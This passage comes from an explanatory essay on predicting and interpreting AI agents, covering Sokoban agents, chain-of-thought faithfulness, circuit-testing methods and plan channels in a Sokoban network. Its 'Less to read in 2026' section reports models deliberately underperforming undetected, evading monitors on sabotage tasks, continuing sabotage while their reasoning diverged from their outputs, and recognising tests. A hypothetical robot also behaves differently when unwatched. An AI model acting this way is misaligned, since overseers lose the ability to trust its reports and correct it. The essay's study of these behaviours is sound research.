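Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for a related task in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They wanted Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether the steps in a self-driving policy's written reasoning fitted together, so they had four people judge 100 of the same examples. Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the step. For four of the five kinds of step, it agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another.

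### Forecasts from plans and from simulation

Engineers who can see inside an agent can use what they find there, as well as its past actions, to predict what it will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests how much this helps in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

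Chung and colleagues trained four agents. MuZero searches through possible futures in a world model, which is a learned simulation of the game, and Thinker learns how to use such a model. DRC has no world model, but it behaves as if it plans. For example, it plays better when it has more time to compute. IMPALA is an ordinary network that shows no sign of planning. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate neural network to predict the next five actions, using up to 50,000 recorded steps. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

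The forecasts for MuZero were right 40% of the time when the predictor was given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when it was also given the line of play that MuZero had examined most in its search. If errors were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. DRC's and IMPALA's internal activations helped moderately, and Chung and colleagues could not tell whether those activations contained plans or just summarized the board more conveniently.

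For DRC and IMPALA, simulation worked better. The team let each agent play five steps ahead in a learned world model and gave the result to the predictor. The resulting forecasts were even better than those based on the planning agents' plans, because the world model copied the game almost perfectly.

The team then made the world model worse in three ways: they shrank it, made the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or showed the player's character slightly out of place. Forecasts from simulation generally lost more accuracy than forecasts from plans. An agent can make a usable plan with a rough model, but an agent running inside a bad simulation encounters states it never saw in training and may act differently than it would in the real game.

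Chung and colleagues also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five moves. The tile had no effect on the score. For DRC and IMPALA, the internal activations did not help at all, probably because the agents had no reason to keep track of the tile. An overseer may care about many things that the agent's reward ignores, and activations may be a poor guide to those.

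So plans are a good basis for predicting agents that plan explicitly, and simulation is a good basis for predicting the others, as long as it is accurate. A good simulation of a board game is easy to learn, but a simulation for an agent that works on the open internet would have to include websites, files and other people's replies.

### The agent's own account

Most language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, which provides another kind of explanation. This text, called a chain of thought, is in plain language and specific to each action, so an overseer can read it and step in before the agent acts. Developers now run monitors, usually other language models, that check the text for signs of trouble.

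A reader can use an agent's chain of thought to predict an action even if the chain of thought doesn't cause it. The agent might choose the action in its internal computation and then write a justification that fits. The reader's predictions would be accurate as long as the justifications matched the actions, but the reader would have no warning when they stopped matching.

Foutter and colleagues worked out this difference for self-driving policies. Their policies write a description of the scene, then a justification, then a manoeuvre such as "turn right", and finally output a path for the car to follow. If the written manoeuvre really determines the path, then overwriting it should change the path accordingly:

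p(path | do(manoeuvre = turn right), camera image) = p(path | turn right)

"Do" means that someone replaces the written manoeuvre by hand. The right-hand side of the equation omits the camera image because the image should influence the path only through the written manoeuvre. If the car stays in its lane after the edit, the policy was using something other than its written reasoning.

Interventions like this are hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues used a weaker test. Its five checks are whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. A trace is consistent only if it passes all five. They prove that faithful reasoning always passes, given a perfect judge. But the test can catch only inconsistent reasoning, so a policy could pass every time and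 still choose its path without relying on the text.

Many traces failed even this test. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a policy trained only to drive accurately wrote fully consistent reasoning 43% of the time. Rewarding consistency as well raised the figure to 61%, but increased the error in the car's path by about 4%. How much of that improvement is real is unclear, because a policy rewarded for consistency might learn to use its reasoning to choose actions, or only to write better justifications for actions it has already chosen.

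The researchers then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The policy trained for consistency chose a suitable path in about 21 scenes and wrote suitable reasoning in 12, but it did both, and the reasoning explained the path, in only 5. The other policies did so in about 3. A lead of two scenes is little evidence that training for consistency helps, and the policies had never seen AI-generated images. But in most of the scenes where the policy trained for consistency chose a suitable path, its reasoning did not explain the choice. In one scene, the policy trained only on accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

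### Less to read in 2026

A chain of thought is most informative when the agent can't do the task without it. If the agent has to write down the steps of a complicated plan, a monitor can see them. But an agent that can work out the plan internally can write something else, or nothing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease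 "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, Astra is also much better than Sol at completing tasks without written reasoning.

OpenAI gives reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

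That last figure is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret alongside the others. If the monitors depend on the written reasoning, they will raise fewer flags for a model that reveals less, even if it behaves no better. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a related problem in Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Researchers started the model partway through a task in which earlier steps had already compromised some research in small ways. The later of two versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its outputs were much more likely than the older models' to differ from its written reasoning. Predictions based on that reasoning would therefore have been least accurate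 when the model was continuing the sabotage, which is when accurate predictions mattered most.

### How far prediction can go

The Sokoban forecasts show that a predictor can be good while understanding little about the agent. Chung and colleagues point out that engineers with a perfect world model could compute an agent's future exactly by running the agent in it. A supervisor with a perfect simulation of the warehouse could forecast every step of the robot's route and still not know why it turns south. The supervisor could also use the simulation to find out what the robot would do if something changed, but only after thinking to test that change. Someone who knows that the robot heads for the side door whenever it is alone doesn't have to work out which change to test.

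The choice of test questions is a more practical weakness. Zhang and colleagues' ambiguous states are a good model for choosing them, because in these states two strategies look alike and are about to diverge. But the experimenters had to know both strategies to find such states, and an overseer who has never thought of the side door can't pick out the states that would reveal it.

Agents that can recognise a test are harder to predict, because their answers under test may not carry over to ordinary use. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports from the Mythos 5.2 system card that, in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked an awareness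 of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, we can't tell how well predictions that succeed in an audit would hold up outside one.

One can reasonably defend prediction as the standard. Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations may not match the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People get along with pets and with one another using rough mental models that are wrong about the underlying mechanisms. Lipton similarly observes that human explanations may come from a different process than the decisions they describe. A pedestrian who wants to know whether a self-driving car will turn left needs only a correct prediction.

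Predicting what the agent will do seems to be enough for the pedestrian. It would also be enough for the warehouse supervisor to learn about the side door, if the predictions covered all 200 states, but not to learn whether the robot was deceiving them. Suppose the supervisor turns off the lights on leaving, and a second robot has a faulty camera that mistakes the side door for the depot in the dark. The two robots would take the same step in every state, so predicting their steps could not distinguish them. To find out which one is in the warehouse, someone would have to examine what happens inside the robot when the lights go out.

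## Testing a claimed mechanism by intervening on it

The robot with the errand and the robot with the faulty camera take the same steps for different reasons. The supervisor's absence changes the destination of the robot with the errand, while the robot with the faulty camera always has the depot as its destination, but darkness makes its network store the wrong position for it. An engineer who found the part of each network that stores the depot's position could tell the robots apart by turning off the lights and overwriting that position with the value it has when the lights are on. The robot with the faulty camera would then head for the real depot. The robot with the errand would still leave by the side door, because its stored position was already correct.

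Researchers call this kind of experiment an intervention. It gives stronger evidence than watching a network, because a component can be active every time a behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. The causal sufficiency test also requires interventions, because researchers must neutralise everything except the claimed mechanism. That mechanism is usually a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections.

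### The indirect-object circuit

The usual tests for circuits go back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which investigated how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, picks the last word of a certain kind of sentence. In one example, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

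To test a circuit, researchers first need a task and a measure of performance. GPT-2 small gives every candidate for the next word a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

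The model has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The team worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent along a chosen path with what it sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the score fell, that path carried information the task needed. They found 26 heads that carry out three main steps:

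1. Some heads detect that a name (John) has occurred twice.
2. Others steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

They then ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over sentences of the same pattern with three unrelated names. This keeps what such sentences have in common, such as their grammar, but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The circuit contains 1.1% of all combinations of head and word position, and it kept 87% of the score. The team left the MLPs working, and the model fails at the task without the ones after the first layer. The 87% therefore also depends on MLPs, which the circuit doesn't explain because it covers only attention heads.

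The account led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked John, the wrong answer, above Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

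### Three requirements for a circuit

Let F(X) be the average score when the components in X work normally and researchers ablate all the others. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, M∖C is everything except the circuit, and ∅ means that nothing works normally. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between F(M) and F(C). Many later papers use ratios, including Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*:

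faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

circuit completeness = [F(M∖C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the whole task alone. Its circuit completeness score is 0, because the rest of the model can't do any of the task without it.

For example, suppose the robot's network has a camera detector and a sound detector that both activate when the supervisor is absent, and a steering unit that turns the robot towards the side door if either detector is active. The score measures how strongly the network prefers the side door to the depot in unwatched states. It is 4 for the whole network and −2 with everything ablated. An engineer proposes a circuit made up of the camera detector and the steering unit. These two components alone still score 4, so faithfulness is (4 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 1. The network scores −2 without them, so circuit completeness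 is (−2 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.

Both scores are perfect, but the circuit is missing the sound detector. The second ratio doesn't reveal this because ablating the circuit also removes the steering unit, which the sound detector needs.

Wang and colleagues' own criterion catches the mistake. They require the circuit and the model to score about the same after researchers ablate any subset K of the circuit from both:

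|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K

If K is the camera detector, the circuit's score falls to −2, while the network still scores 4 because of the sound detector. The difference of 6 shows that the circuit leaves out the sound detector.

This test removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model, then compares their scores. Testing every possible K is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found small differences. They then searched for bad cases by adding one head to K at a time, and found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score of 3.56. Their circuit failed this test badly even though it kept 87% of the model's score when no heads were removed from it.

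The third requirement, minimality, is that the circuit contains nothing useless. For each component v, there must be some subset K of the rest of the circuit for which ablating v as well makes a real difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K

In a circuit with all three of the robot's components, ablating only the camera detector changes nothing. But if the engineer ablates the sound detector first, ablating the camera detector then lowers the score from 4 to −2, so the camera detector belongs in the circuit. A wheel-temperature sensor would fail this test because ablating it would never make a difference, whichever other components were ablated first. All 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit passed, though ablating some of them changed the score by only about 1%.

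Faithfulness alone can favour the worse account. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head. Its score was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's score differed from the model's by 0.46. However, the simpler circuit was much easier to prove incomplete.

### Switching the supervisor variable

Ablation can show that a component matters, but it reveals little about what the component represents. Suppose the errand robot's network has a unit that is 1 when the supervisor is present and 0 otherwise, and that the robot spends equal time in every cell. Setting the unit to zero sends the robot towards the side door even when the supervisor is watching, and changes the robot's action in about half of the logged steps. Setting it to its average in the log, 0.99, makes the robot act almost as if the supervisor were always there, and changes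 its action in only about 0.5% of them. An engineer who used the average might conclude that the unit hardly matters.

A more informative experiment is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which gives a component the value it would have had in another state. In the warehouse, it would work like this:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small model with four variables: the robot's cell, whether the supervisor is present, the destination and the next step. The supervisor's presence determines the destination, and the destination and the cell determine the step.
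2. Match each variable to a part of the network.
3. Run the network on an unwatched state and record the value of the supervisor unit.
4. Run it on a watched state with the robot in the eighth column, but overwrite the supervisor unit with the recorded value.
5. Make the same change in the small model and compare the two results.

The small model predicts that the robot will step west towards the side door instead of east towards the depot. If the robot does so, the unit has the role the hypothesis gives it, at least in this state.

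Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the share of matching results as a score, called interchange intervention accuracy, in *MIB*, a benchmark for testing such methods. They warn that careless sampling can leave out the pairs of states that matter. If the engineer draws both states at random from the warehouse log, the supervisor's presence differs in only about 2% of pairs, and the two routes require different steps in half of those. A unit that did nothing would score 99% overall but zero on the pairs where the hypothesis predicts a different step.

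One of the benchmark's hypotheses is that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If so, a model working out 17 + 25 should carry a one, and replacing that carry with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. With the best method and layer, this worked 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The models may add in another way, or the methods may not have found the right part of the network. By comparison, interventions on the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions succeeded up to 88% of the time.

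### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition behind these experiments. Let L be the network, H the small model and i an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's values into the small model's, and ω translates interventions. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers:

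τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the small model. The small model must therefore match the network's outputs and also agree with it when someone changes their inner parts.

An abstraction can leave out a lot and still meet this condition. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with thirteen variables that implements a logic circuit with seven. One of the circuit's variables corresponds to whether two of the network's units are equal, and four of the network's units correspond to nothing in the circuit. The circuit is an exact account of the network at that level of detail, but it would be no use to someone who needed to know about those four units.

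The translation must not be too flexible, however. Philosophers have long worried that with a loose enough translation, almost any physical system could count as performing almost any computation. If an engineer can choose any complicated function of the robot's activations as its "supervisor variable", the function itself may perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

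Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making every swap that the hypothesis implies is harmless. If the supervisor unit represents only whether the supervisor is present, its values in any two watched states should be interchangeable. The engineer replaces its value in one watched state with its value from another, chosen at random. For parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any state. The engineer makes all these swaps together and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If the unit also represented the robot's column, the swaps would make the robot start turning in the wrong places.

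Swapping details that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis tests what the hypothesis leaves out as well as what it includes. But if every detail is relevant under the hypothesis, there is nothing to swap and it passes automatically, so a good result means little unless the hypothesis is much simpler than the network.

All these methods test what a variable does more directly than what it represents. If the lights always go off when the supervisor leaves, a unit that tracks the light and a unit that tracks the supervisor have the same value in every normal state. To tell them apart, the engineer has to create unusual states, such as one where the supervisor is standing in the dark.

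### Backups and logic gates

The robot's two detectors are invented, but Wang and colleagues found the same arrangement in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. They suspect the backups exist because training randomly switched off parts of the network, which rewards spare capacity.

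*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why standard searches miss backups. It sorts connections by how a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an ADDER gate adds up their separate contributions, and an OR gate, like the one the robot's detectors feed, needs any one of them.

There are two basic ways to search for important components. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts one component at a time. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one at a time. In Chen and colleagues' toy network, A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. If each working gate contributes 1, the results are:

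| Component | Output when noising corrupts it | Output when denoising restores it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 (inputs to the AND gate) | falls from 2 to 1 | stays at 0 |
| A3 or A4 (inputs to the OR gate) | stays at 2 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Either gate | falls from 2 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising misses the inputs to the OR gate, and denoising misses the inputs to the AND gate. Some searches permanently remove components that seem useless when tested. If such a search tests A3 first, it removes A3, which makes A4 essential, so A4 stays in the circuit. If it tests A4 first, it removes A4 and keeps A3. This helps explain why repeated searches return different circuits.

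Chen and colleagues combine the two methods. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the circuits this found damaged performance more than removing same-sized circuits found by noising alone, so the combined method missed less of what the model used. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same role, as expected of backups. Both kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, and Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show that theirs are better in practice.

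Even the combined method can miss components that matter, because it assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. Suppose the robot's camera detector needs two cameras and its sound detector needs two microphones. Corrupting one camera changes nothing, because the sound detector still works. Restoring one camera in a fully corrupted run also changes nothing, because the camera detector needs both. Testing the four sensors one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters.

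### What a benchmark can standardise

A circuit's score also depends on what researchers keep when they test it, because a circuit can be defined as a set of components or as a set of connections between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two definitions for 75 circuits in five models that had to copy a sequence of words. A search had selected particular connections, but a common test also keeps all the other outgoing connections of the components involved. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The stricter test, which keeps only the selected connections, also showed that quite different circuits could do the task equally well.

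Most earlier papers used their own prompts, ablations and version of faithfulness, so their scores were not comparable. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark fixes these choices for four tasks, including the indirect-object task, arithmetic and science questions. It pairs each prompt with a fixed second prompt, and ablating a component means replacing its value with the one it has on the second prompt. The benchmark measures the ratio form of faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Some of the test data is private.

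Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals, and gave each goal its own measure. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes. Higher is better, so it favors circuits of components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance is the average distance between faithfulness and 1. Zero is best, so a circuit scores worse if it either outperforms the model or falls short of it.

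On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best methods that select connections had a distance of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.27 for the best method that selects whole components and 0.75 for random circuits. On hard science questions, the best result for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18.

The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a particular circuit, to check the methods against a known answer. They measured how well each method ranked the real connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. The method that patches every connection in turn was the best on GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02, but it scored 0.28 here, worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the failure. They also point out that testing connections one at a time can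 misjudge their joint effect, as happens with backups. A method that finds highly faithful circuits in one model can therefore pick the wrong connections in another.

### Circuits made of single neurons

An attention head is a large component that may do several jobs, so researchers want circuits made of smaller parts. Many assumed that single neurons were unsuitable because each responds to a mixture of unrelated things. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features reproduce the original activity imperfectly, so part of the model's behaviour remains unexplained.

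Arora and colleagues found that neurons work just as well for building small circuits. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". When they estimated each neuron's importance more accurately, a circuit of about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons had a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness score near 0, both close to ideal.

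One study examined questions that require the model to go from a city to its state, and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activity changed the model's answer.

This account is much more detailed than a list of heads, and it describes the model's own parts instead of an approximation. But the agreement task uses four simple sentence patterns, with 40 test pairs for each. The circuit also includes no attention heads, which have to carry information from the subject to the verb. And because Arora and colleagues measured circuit completeness with the ratio, a backup that works through neurons already in the circuit could go unnoticed, as the robot's sound detector did.

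### How a model learns labels from its prompt

By late 2026, researchers were applying these tests to more general abilities. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt might contain twelve sentences, with "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each complaint, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can't have memorised the answer in training.

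In Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 attention heads, the circuit works roughly as follows. About twenty "writer" heads store the category of each example sentence at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads find labels whose stored category matches the new sentence and copy them towards the output. A separate signal allows this copying when some label has occurred more than once. About two dozen "brake" heads reduce support for the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

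Gao and Gao tested sufficiency by keeping only the named heads and the MLPs in the last layers, and replacing every other head's output with its output on a similar prompt. They did this only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. The heads that write the labels had already run normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels, not how it stores them. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The scores below are derived from their results.

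| Heads kept at the last position | Labels such as foo and bar | Labels such as zorp and quil |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 in the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 in the larger circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao report that the circuit's 79 heads keep about 60% of the score. Dividing the circuit's score by the model's gives 49% for foo and bar and 59% for zorp and quil. Subtracting the score with no heads from both before dividing gives 59% and 51%, so foo and bar now has the higher percentage. The circuit does far better than a random set of about the same number of heads, which scores about the same as no heads.

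The choice of replacement values mattered even more. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, an earlier version of the circuit did no better than random heads or no heads, because the replacements were so unlike the heads' normal outputs that they disrupted everything. They also report first making the mistake of taking replacement values from the next prompt in the file, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels and so still held useful information. With those values, the 79 heads seemed to beat the whole model by 0.49 on foo and bar. After the correction, they fell short by 0.28.

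Minimality is harder to establish here than in GPT-2 small. Ablating twenty readers together lowers the score by 0.74, but no single reader accounts for more than 0.09. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer, so a score of 1.3 requires at least seven heads. Gao and Gao therefore describe groups of heads instead of a minimal list. They did not run Wang and colleagues' test of each head after ablating others.

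The circuit also depended on the prompts. When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", the heads found with arbitrary labels preserved only about a quarter of the score contributed by the examples. A further search found 110 more heads, bringing the circuit to 189. These extra heads had behaved similarly with arbitrary labels but had hardly affected the answer, so a search using only arbitrary labels was unlikely to include them.

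### When a circuit beats the model

With arbitrary labels, the 189 heads score more than twice as high as the whole model. Gao and Gao explain that many of the heads they removed suppress the answer, so removing them strengthens it. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

That conclusion is reasonable if "complete" means that the circuit contains enough to produce the right answer, but much less convincing if the circuit is supposed to explain what the model does. On foo and bar, keeping the 189 heads overshoots the model's score by 0.89, while keeping no heads undershoots it by 0.69. On zorp and quil, the figures are 1.26 and 0.95. The 189-head circuit is therefore further from the model than an empty circuit is, and the 79-head circuit is the closest of the three. The overshoot would raise the circuit performance ratio, which counts as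 better, but it would also raise the circuit-model distance, which counts as worse.

When Gao and Gao removed the 24 brake heads they had identified, the score almost tripled, but the model began to favour whichever label it had seen last. The brake heads are part of how the model behaves, so an explanation that omitted them would overstate the model's confidence and could miss why that confidence is sometimes low.

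An overseer should investigate a score above 100%. Suppose an engineer finds a circuit that sends the warehouse robot to the depot, and the circuit alone produces a stronger preference for the depot than the whole network does. Something outside the circuit must be weakening that preference. It might be a harmless correction, such as slowing down for obstacles, or the errand.

A score of exactly 100% doesn't prove that a circuit matches the model either, because the score is an average. Suppose the model scores the same on both halves of a set of prompts. A circuit that reaches 50% of the model's score on each prompt in one half and 150% on each prompt in the other would average 100% without matching the model on any prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that average faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs. To find such failures, researchers have to compare the circuit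 with the model one prompt at a time, including on prompts where the model makes mistakes.

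## How much of a Sokoban-playing agent has been explained

The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for in-context learning each account for only one of a model's many abilities. Researchers have come closer to explaining a whole policy in DRC(3,3), a network that only plays Sokoban, the box-pushing game from the forecasting experiments. The network has about 1.29 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small.

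### The game and the network

Each Sokoban level here is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels, without being given the rules or a search procedure. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones.

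The network's working memory consists of 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The network updates its channels with kernels, small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. The same kernel applies to every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and a final block of ordinary neurons turns the result into a step up, down, left or right. Because the memory carries over from one move to the next, the state in π(a|s) has to include the history of the level so far.

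### From planning-like behaviour to readable plans

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Because a DRC network has no world model, they looked for signs of planning in its behaviour. A network trained on levels with four boxes did only 3.5% worse on levels with seven. When they made it wait up to ten steps before its first move, so that it could compute for longer on the same board, it did about 5% better on medium levels.

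These results suggest planning, but a large stock of rules of thumb might produce them too. At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on such networks. These are simple classifiers that try to predict one fact from a network's activations. For each square, the most useful probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares give a route for every box. In the 2024 study, the probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

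Both teams also changed the activations to check that the networks use these plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's memory to erase the short route and start the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of the same size. Bush and colleagues' pictures of the decoded plans also showed routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time.

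The 2024 study found a likely reason why extra time helps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though each step lowers its score. Its decoded plan improved 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six steps to compute before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain computing time.

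*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports similar evidence from the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network holds information about more than one line of play and about moves up to seven ahead, though only faintly at that distance. The look-ahead mechanism depends on the position. One attention head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other positions. An explanation based on one kind of puzzle could therefore be wrong about another.

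### Path channels

The probes combined many channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that people can read much of the plan from single channels. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high value on a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels use low values instead, and many are offset from the board by about a square. The team inspected all 96 channels by hand and corrected for the offsets.

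| Group | Channels | What the values mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box paths | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in a given direction |
| Agent paths | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in a given direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The coming step, at the agent's square or across the whole grid |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
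| No label | 21 | No pattern that the team could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done, then passes it to a short-term channel.

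### How the network builds a plan

The plan-extension kernels, which connect path channels to one another, do most of the work. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that read the board start short paths at the boxes and the targets. A path from a box runs forwards, and a path from a target runs backwards.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each path by a square at a time. Those that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
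3. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values, which stop the path from running through them.
4. When a path hits a wall, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. The path weakens, and another branch can take over.
5. Where short-term paths in different directions share a square, each suppresses the others until only the strongest remains.

Other kernels copy the box's path into the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The next-action channels pick out the step at the agent's square. After the agent moves, the new view of the board cancels the step just taken.

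Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fourth step on a level where a path ran up a corridor, turned right and hit a wall. Normally the path shrank back and the network found another way. When they changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the network's plan went through the wall. Across 512 levels, making this change in long-term channels prevented the path from shrinking in 85.1% of cases, compared with 48.9% for short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

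Nothing in the five steps measures how long a path is. The network usually takes the shortest route, but on this account only because shorter paths join up sooner. To test this, the team wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Someone who had only watched the agent play would probably have thought that it prefers short routes, and so predicted the first case wrongly.

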